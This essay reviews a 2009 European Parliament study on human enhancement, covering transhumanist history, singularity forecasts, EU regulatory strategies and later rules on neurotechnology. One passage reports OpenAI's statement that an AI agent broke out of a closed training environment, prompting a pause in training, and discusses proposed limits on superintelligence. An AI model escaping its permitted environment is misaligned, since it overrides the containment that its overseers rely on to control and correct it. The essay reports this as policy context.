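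The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had named this habit in *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007). A writer says that *if* a technology arrives, certain consequences will follow. A few pages later the writer has dropped the "if", and the consequences seem to demand action today. Nordmann thought that ethicists who argue this way neglect existing problems.

Other philosophers disagreed. Roache argued in *Ethics, speculation, and values* that the issue of speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable rather than what is current or most likely. This is partly right, since people sensibly insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, but an insurer still has to estimate how often houses burn. In a later chapter, Grunwald concluded that ethics depends on assumptions about the future, so someone has to examine how well founded they are. This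 is a better rule than a general suspicion of speculation, and it applies to people who dismiss a forecast as well as to those who make it.

### From Winwood Reade to Julian Huxley

Coenen and colleagues trace what they call the ideology of extreme progress to Winwood Reade, a British writer and explorer of Africa who knew Charles Darwin. In *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), Reade predicted that science would give people new bodies, and that they would invent immortality and then colonise space. Coenen calls this the "ideological nucleus of modern transhumanism" and explains it as a response to Darwin. If humans were animals with a lowly origin, they could recover their dignity by taking charge of their own evolution. The novelist H. G. Wells drew a similar lesson in a 1902 lecture, saying that "man is not final".

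Scientists then added technical detail. In his 1923 talk *Daedalus*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined ectogenesis, the growth of babies outside the womb. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He expected machinery to replace most of the human body and electrical connections to join brains into shared minds, which would spread through space. People who preferred the old ways could live happily on Earth in what he called a "human zoo", secretly controlled by the transformed elite. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the term "transhumanism" in the 1950s. His brother Aldous had written *Brave New World*, partly in answer to Haldane, so the opposing sides of the later debate had predecessors who were actual brothers.

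This history corrects a mistake made by many people in the debate, who presented radical enhancement as a new idea that recent science had made unavoidable. Bernal had described much of it before anyone had built an electronic computer. The political conclusion is less convincing. Coenen and colleagues stress that the ideology has collectivist and technocratic roots, and they argue that its modern followers are not liberals in the sense of valuing individual freedom above all else. But they also report that most transhumanists were liberal about research, drugs and "morphological freedom", the right to reshape one's own body. Coenen later observed that the same visions had fitted into British imperialism, communism and digital capitalism. If so, we can infer little from their origin about the politics of someone who holds them today.

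The religious comparison has a similar weakness, because a forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be correct. Coenen and colleagues call the worldview a technological eschatology, a doctrine of last things in which machines bring about the salvation that Christians expect from God. In *Human Enhancement Study*, slides for a later workshop in Parliament, Coenen, Smits and colleagues (2012) note that Christian authors had made the same criticism. The resemblance is real, and Haldane's and Bernal's own writings support it.

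Transhumanists writing about their movement in general answered parts of this account. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, agrees that Enlightenment thinkers turned the Christian expectation of a Kingdom of Heaven into a belief in inevitable human progress. He rejects the inevitability, writing that science supports only uncertainty and that humanity may regress or destroy itself. His position is hard to reconcile with the picture of a movement that simply believes in destiny, but it also fits badly with his own association's declaration. Hughes (2009), in *TechnoProgressive Biopolitics and Human Enhancement*, presents enhancement as a dispute among progressives, some of whom defend it on progressive grounds. Coenen and colleagues had dismissed the movement's social ideals as a vague or watered-down social democracy.

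Coenen (2015) kept the main thesis in *The earth as our footstool*, arguing that the visions have stayed more or less the same since the early twentieth century, apart from "some updates" to the technologies. In another article, Coenen grants that not all transhumanists share every goal in the declaration.

### Machines more intelligent than people

The singularity, as Coenen and colleagues describe it, is an expected moment after which a powerful artificial intelligence, and possibly a greatly altered human species, will shape a world utterly unlike the present one. They say little about the people associated with the idea:

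| Person | What the study reports |
|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | A mathematician and science fiction author who developed the notion of a singularity in the 1990s |
| Hans Moravec | A roboticist and "father figure" of transhumanism, who thought that people would be able to transfer a mind to a computer |
| Ray Kurzweil | The leading figure among believers in the singularity, who expected it in his lifetime and thought that intelligence would later spread until the universe "woke up" |
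| Nick Bostrom | A philosopher and transhumanist leader who imagined a posthuman future of lasting happiness |

The word "superintelligence" does not appear in this discussion, and neither do Bostrom's views on intelligent machines. Coenen and colleagues complain that Kurzweil's future is full of advanced gadgets but seldom contains a different kind of society. That is a good criticism of his imagination, but it doesn't affect whether superhuman machines will arrive.

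Coenen and colleagues come closest to the technical question when they discuss a special issue on the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineers' organisation. Critics in the issue called the idea wishful thinking and pseudoscientific fantasy. They list the critics' verdicts without the reasons for them, and then ask why a respected magazine had given believers any space.

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, and he proposed severe restrictions on research. *Human Enhancement* describes how Joy's essay made transhumanism famous, but doesn't assess whether he was right about robots. The dangers it takes seriously come from people. An authoritarian government might use implants and drugs to control its citizens, or those who own the technology might rewrite the rules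 of social life. The study doesn't consider the danger of a machine that its makers can't control.

*Human Enhancement* acknowledges at one point that if some of the bolder forecasts were realistic, announcing a revolution might be a serious attempt to study the future and not a rhetorical strategy. It could then have examined what computers could do in 2009, how fast they were improving and which obstacles remained. Instead it answers that the forecast belongs to a larger worldview and is less about the near or medium term than about the coming of a new age. But Kurzweil expected the singularity within his lifetime, as the same passage notes, and a prediction with a deadline can be tested. In 2014, Coenen more explicitly set aside the question of whether such visions were serious predictions, in order to ask what needs they expressed.

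The origin of a belief is a legitimate subject for a historian, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true or whether a parliament should prepare. Bernal's essay described electrical links between brains and machines as well as a human zoo, and by 2026 surgeons were implanting a simple commercial version of those links.

The historical argument is also weakest on superhuman machines. Coenen and colleagues first say that writers had developed all the visions in the transhumanist declaration more than eighty years earlier. Those visions include overcoming the limits of artificial intellects. A few paragraphs later they make an exception for "far-reaching visions of artificial intelligence", computer technology and possibly nanotechnology. The exception is correct, since Reade and Bernal could hardly have foreseen software. But it means the expectation of superhuman machines needs its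 own explanation, and computers are the obvious place to look for one. In 2014 Coenen repeated the exception for the digital revolution but kept the overall thesis.

The best argument in *Human Enhancement* is that hype can distort research policy whether or not a forecast, such as machines surpassing people, comes true. Coenen and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which scientists, officials, companies and even critical scholars compete to offer the most spectacular vision. Frightening visions work as well as hopeful ones, because a technology that might end the world also sounds worth funding. The money and attention these visions attract are then unavailable for problems such as the diseases of the poor.

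The reply is a good argument against exaggeration in general, and officials would have done well to remember it, but it doesn't justify leaving the forecast unexamined. Whether attention to a remote danger is wasted depends partly on how remote it is, and twenty years of early research might be worthwhile if the danger is real. The study's main example is also mixed evidence, since the NBIC initiative failed to win its funding programme but did prompt European officials to set up a response.

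In 2009 Coenen and colleagues found it remarkable that an Intel executive spoke publicly about machines more intelligent than people. By late 2026 the companies building such systems were proposing rules for them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist had proposed this measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The company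 also said that an AI agent had broken out of a closed training environment, and that in September it had responded by temporarily halting training and tests of its strongest models. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it. The study's question of who gains from such a vision still applies, since OpenAI sells products and has an interest in restraining its competitors. But the study offers almost no help with the decisions developers now face about how far machines should exceed people and how people can keep control of them.

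## What did the study ask the EU to do, and what happened?

Coenen and colleagues asked the European Union to set up a body that would work out which values the EU should use to judge enhancement technologies, and they described several strategies the body could choose from. They didn't ask the EU to ban or approve any particular drug or implant. EU advisers had already discussed enhancement in some detail, but official statements were rare.

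### Earlier European positions

In 2004 an expert group set up in response to the American NBIC initiative objected to "engineering of the mind", meaning physically altering or enhancing the brain. It preferred "engineering for the mind", which improves the surroundings in which people think. But the group saw risks in this too, and asked whether people would still have a protected right to opt out if engineers designed whole environments to steer their behaviour. It worried most about enhancing soldiers, partly because companies might later sell civilian versions of the technology.

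The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, was more specific in its 2005 opinion on electronic implants. It wanted to ban implants that change a person's identity, memory or perception of themselves and others, and implants that people use to dominate others or coerce those without implants. It would have allowed enhancing implants only to bring people into the normal range, if they wished, or to improve their health prospects, for example by making them resistant to HIV. The ban on changing memory, read literally, would also cover a chip that restores memory after brain damage, so it would have needed an exception for treatment.

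The Commission's 2008 code of conduct for nanotechnology research was much milder. It warned only against non-therapeutic enhancement "leading to addiction" and research solely for the "illicit enhancement" of the body's performance, so a legal, non-addictive enhancer would have complied. The code fell far short of a proposal, made during the public consultation, to ban a wide range of enhancement technologies.

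Officials in the Commission's research department seemed to disagree about whether the EU was paying for enhancement research. The former head of the department's nanotechnology unit said the EU funded none. Another official described EU projects on an artificial hand and on electrical stimulation of the retina as possible contributions to a "reconstruction of man". Coenen and colleagues suggest that the first official didn't count prosthetics as enhancement.

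### Five strategies

The study sets out five possible strategies for the EU, from a total ban to laissez-faire, and rejects both extremes. To ban any technology that alters "human nature", lawmakers would have to define it and say which changes to it are acceptable, and Coenen and colleagues thought this might be impossible. A ban would also outlaw some technologies already in use.

Laissez-faire most closely resembled the situation in 2009. Coenen and colleagues expected it to produce different rules in each country, patients travelling to wherever the rules were loosest, and pressure on national health systems to offer what their neighbours offered. The EU would also have no criteria for deciding which research to fund. These are good arguments for coordination, but differing national rules are not quite laissez-faire. Twenty-seven countries could have different rules and still regulate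 enhancement very strictly, and the EU already had procedures for approving medicines.

To compare the other three strategies, suppose a company develops a pill that modestly improves recall in healthy adults. As Coenen and colleagues explain, drug regulators weighed a medicine's benefit to patients against its side effects. They had no procedure for considering whether students or employees would feel forced to take it.

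Under a *reasoned pro-enhancement approach*, the EU would openly fund research on non-therapeutic enhancement within its existing ethical rules. It could pay for trials of the pill in healthy people and start a public discussion about relaxing drug policy to let adults buy it without a diagnosis. The main danger is that harmful effects might appear only after years of use. Coenen and colleagues also doubted that such products would do much for the European economy.

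A *reasoned restrictive approach* would apply the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act against a serious risk before anyone has proved the harm. The company would have to show that its pill offered something that better teaching, more sleep or another technology did not. The small effects found in trials of existing drugs would probably not be enough. Some uses, such as military ones, might be banned.

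In a *systematic case-by-case approach*, the EU would consult everyone directly affected and experts from all relevant fields each time someone proposed an enhancement. For the pill, those consulted might include students, teachers, employers, trade unions and doctors. The experts the team met in Brussels had agreed that rules should target specific applications rather than whole technologies, so the EU might accept the pill for surgeons on night duty and reject it for schoolchildren. This flexibility would require a permanent regulatory system, and the EU would have to avoid taking a general position on enhancement.

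The three approaches overlap a good deal. A restrictive policy also needs criteria for testing each technology, and a supportive one still has to reject some. They differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Leonhard Hennen, who co-wrote the study, made this point at the expert meeting in The Hague. He said that under a case-by-case system, patients would demand each new treatment at once, and the authorities would have to explain why it might be a bad idea. French law on embryo testing, by contrast, allowed tests only to prevent serious diseases, and the parents had to show that a condition qualified.

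The participants in The Hague also noticed that the "case by case" approach did not define a case. Embryo testing could be one case, or each gene a clinic tests for could be its own case. Regulators would need new rules for every development if cases were narrow, and would lose the flexibility that made the approach attractive if cases were broad.

### The workshop of February 2009

The team presented the three remaining strategies to Parliament on 24 February 2009, with a speaker for each. Andy Miah presented the pro-enhancement approach. He described a move from a "genetic lottery" to a life that people can affect by choice, and said that supporting enhancement did not mean accepting every technology. He distinguished three kinds: technologies that make people more resilient, for which he saw a reasonable case; those of contested value, such as some cosmetic surgery; and radical ones that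 would extend the upper limits of human height or lifespan.

Roberto Mordacci, a philosopher from Milan, spoke for the restrictive approach, although he expected that the three might not differ very much in practice. In Miah's own notes on the workshop, the title of Mordacci's talk even includes "Cautionary Permissive?" as an alternative to "Restrictive". Mordacci wanted the EU to permit an enhancement if it passed five tests. It must not:

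- intentionally disfigure the human body;
- intentionally narrow what a person can desire, for example by creating someone who only wants to run;
- impair the use of reason;
- impede free choice;
- violate people's equal dignity by causing discrimination or unfairness.

Coenen and colleagues recommended these tests as a starting point for the EU's framework. They are clearer than a ban on changing human nature because they protect specific things people value. The recall pill would pass the first two easily. It might fail the third if it made users remember more but consider fewer sides of an argument. A trial could check this. The fifth test is the hardest to apply. If only wealthy students could afford the pill, it would arguably cause unfairness, but so does private tuition, and Mordacci's list has no threshold for how much unfairness is too much.

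Tsjalling Swierstra, a Dutch philosopher, presented the case-by-case approach. He argued that technology and morality change each other, so Europe should learn from small, reversible local experiments. He preferred moratoria to permanent bans, because engineers may later remove the side effects that justified a ban. He expected the law to regulate health, safety and the environment, but he didn't want it to settle what a good life is.

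In one exchange, Jorgo Chatzimarkakis, a member of Parliament and of the STOA Panel, imagined a lorry driver who struggles to concentrate on long journeys and needs a brain chip to stay alert. Klavs Birkholm of the Danish Council of Ethics replied that the employer would then want the other drivers to have chips too. According to Miah's notes, Miah answered that the law already limits working hours, so this was a question about working conditions. Swierstra thought a chip might take responsibility away from an employer who worked the drivers too hard.

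Miah's answer is strong. If the law protects drivers from exhausting shifts, it can presumably also stop employers from demanding implants, without needing a general theory of enhancement. But the answer works less well for self-employed drivers, who may choose a chip because their competitors have one.

Chatzimarkakis wanted a "red line", with open discussion of everything short of it. Swierstra objected that a red line implies that anything on the permitted side is unproblematic. Malcolm Harbour, another member of Parliament, suggested copying the EU's policy on stem cells, which was to fund research in the countries that allowed it and leave the others alone.

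Coenen and colleagues report that the participants "seemed to favour" the case-by-case approach. Many of them had a professional interest in the subject, so their preference is weak evidence of European opinion. The study didn't choose among the three strategies, but left that decision to the body it proposed that the EU create.

### The proposed body and its precedent

Coenen and colleagues offered two models for this body. Parliament could appoint a temporary committee, as it had done for human genetics in 2000, or the Commission could form a working group with members of Parliament in it, similar to its 2004 group on genetic testing. In either case, the main task would be to write a *normative framework*, an agreed set of values and criteria for judging enhancement technologies. The body would also:

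- assess how well the technologies work and what risks they carry;
- advise on which research the EU should fund;
- define the limits within which each country could make its own rules;
- monitor private research in Europe, and research elsewhere;
- survey public opinion and involve citizens in the debate.

This is a lot to ask of a temporary body. A committee can write criteria and then dissolve, but monitoring research is useful only if it continues, and Coenen and colleagues had said that a case-by-case policy would need a permanent mechanism. A parliamentary committee also cannot set binding limits for member states, so its framework would have depended on later legislation.

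The committee on human genetics was also a discouraging precedent. Parliament set it up in December 2000, with Luxembourg's Robert Goebbels as chairman. In November 2001 the committee approved a report by the Italian member Francesco Fiori, but later that month the full Parliament rejected it by 316 votes to 37, with 47 abstentions (AgenSIR, *A grave vacuum*, 2001).

The members had first changed the text in ways that satisfied almost nobody. There were some 200 amendments, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetics report rejected by European Parliament*, and the German conservative Peter Liese said that no text was better than a "fully contradictory" one. The Socialists had decided in advance to vote against it, and many Christian Democrats seem to have done the same. Parliament had called for a ban on reproductive cloning in an earlier vote, according to Agence Europe's *European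 Parliament rejects report of its temporary committee on human genetics* (2001), so CORDIS's headline, *Parliament rejects move to ban human cloning*, is misleading.

Coenen and colleagues offered the committee as a model without mentioning this defeat. The defeat doesn't prove that a committee on enhancement would have failed too, because the 2001 debate was largely about embryos and cloning, which divide people more sharply than pills against tiredness. But enhancement also includes embryo selection, so a framework covering the whole field would have reopened the same argument. A committee limited to drugs and brain stimulation might have had a better chance in the plenary.

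### How people received the study

Some early reports treated the proposed committee as a settled plan. BioEdge announced in 2009 that a committee of the European Parliament would study the subject over the coming months. TechRadar's *EU advises on posthuman cyborg future* reported that Parliament would debate enhancement to establish an advisory committee. Both drew on Miah's newspaper essay *Make me a superhero* (2009), where he wrote that decisions about enhancing ourselves and our children had reached Parliament's attention. Nanowerk (2009) was more careful, describing the committee in July as a proposal by the study's authors.

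In 2013 there was still no such body, judging by a book on enhancement that the Conference of European Churches published that year. In its opening chapter, the ethicist Ruud ter Meulen wrote that Europe had no regulatory measures or normative frameworks explicitly about human enhancement. Coenen agreed in his chapter that European policy-makers had not developed substantial activities on the topic, "let alone adopted a political stance". He did cite a written question from one member of Parliament, which the health commissioner answered, and a mention of enhancement in a resolution on nanotechnology. There is no sign that Parliament or the Commission created the body later.

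STOA continued to work on the subject. Its next project began within months of the study and looked at the bio-engineering of living things, the body, the brain and intelligent machines. In an interim report, *Making Perfect Life* (2010), van Est, Stemerding and colleagues acknowledged that they were building on the enhancement study, and Mirjam Schuijff, who co-wrote that study, was on their team. The project ended with a workshop in Parliament in October 2011 and a final report, also titled *Making Perfect Life* (European Parliament, 2012), on the challenges of governing these fields. Parliament thus received more advice on a wider subject, but the question of a framework for enhancement stayed open.

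The churches took more interest in the study than the legislators did. On 26 April 2012, STOA and the Conference of European Churches held a joint workshop in Parliament. According to the programme, Coenen presented the 2009 study, and Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Anglican speakers followed. About a hundred people attended. In their closing statement, which the 2013 book reprints, the churches said that some forms of enhancement might express Christian freedom and others might carry unacceptable risks. They also said that "enhancement" was too vague a concept, so people should concentrate on particular cases. Stuart Blume had made much the same complaint in The Hague.

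Ter Meulen's chapter drew partly on EPOCH, an EU-funded project on ethics in policy-making. He wanted the EU to look beyond the safety of products and ask what European societies hoped to gain from them. He also noted that the EU could legally control the safety of an enhancement drug sold over the counter, but could not tell member states to provide one through their health services. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on EPOCH also criticises advisers for still making too little use of research on the social, economic and political aspects of new technologies.

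SIENNA gave more practical advice. Erden and Brey wrote their guidance for ethics reviewers, who examine research proposals one at a time. This is close to a case-by-case approach, but it applies only to EU-funded research and not to companies that sell finished products.

These projects show that the study was used as a reference for a long time. Some of that use reflects continuity of staff, since ITAS took part in both EPOCH and *Making Perfect Life*. The projects don't show that Parliament or the Commission made a decision because of the study. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Health and technology in life sciences* (2014) lists *Making Perfect Life* and the 2012 workshop among STOA's activities but does not record any influence.

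### The rules that came later

At the 2012 workshop, van Est (2012) pointed out a specific gap in the law. Neurofeedback trains people to change their own brain activity while they watch a recording of it. Companies that sold it as a therapy had to follow the EU's rules for medical devices, but companies that sold very similar equipment for gaming or enhancement did not. Coenen and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2009, expecting the device rules to cover any enhancement based on a brain–computer interface because the legal definition included products that modify a "physiological process".

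The EU later closed part of this gap. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation also covers certain products without a medical purpose, including equipment that stimulates the brain by sending electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull. In 2022 the Commission put this equipment in the highest risk class. A company that sells a stimulation headset to healthy gamers therefore has to meet strict safety requirements even if it makes no medical claim. Neurofeedback equipment that only records brain activity isn't in this group, because it sends no current into the brain.

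Other institutions have addressed the privacy of brain data. STOA published a study on mental privacy in 2024. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers both medical and non-medical uses but is not binding.

There is no evidence that the 2009 study led to any of these measures, and together they don't amount to its case-by-case approach. The device rules do require products to be assessed individually, and they target a particular application, as the experts in Brussels had wanted. A headset must be safe and perform as its maker intends, but the rules don't oblige anyone to consult the employees or students who might feel pressed to wear it, or to compare it with a good night's sleep. The rules also don't apply to the recall pill, because drugs come under separate legislation.
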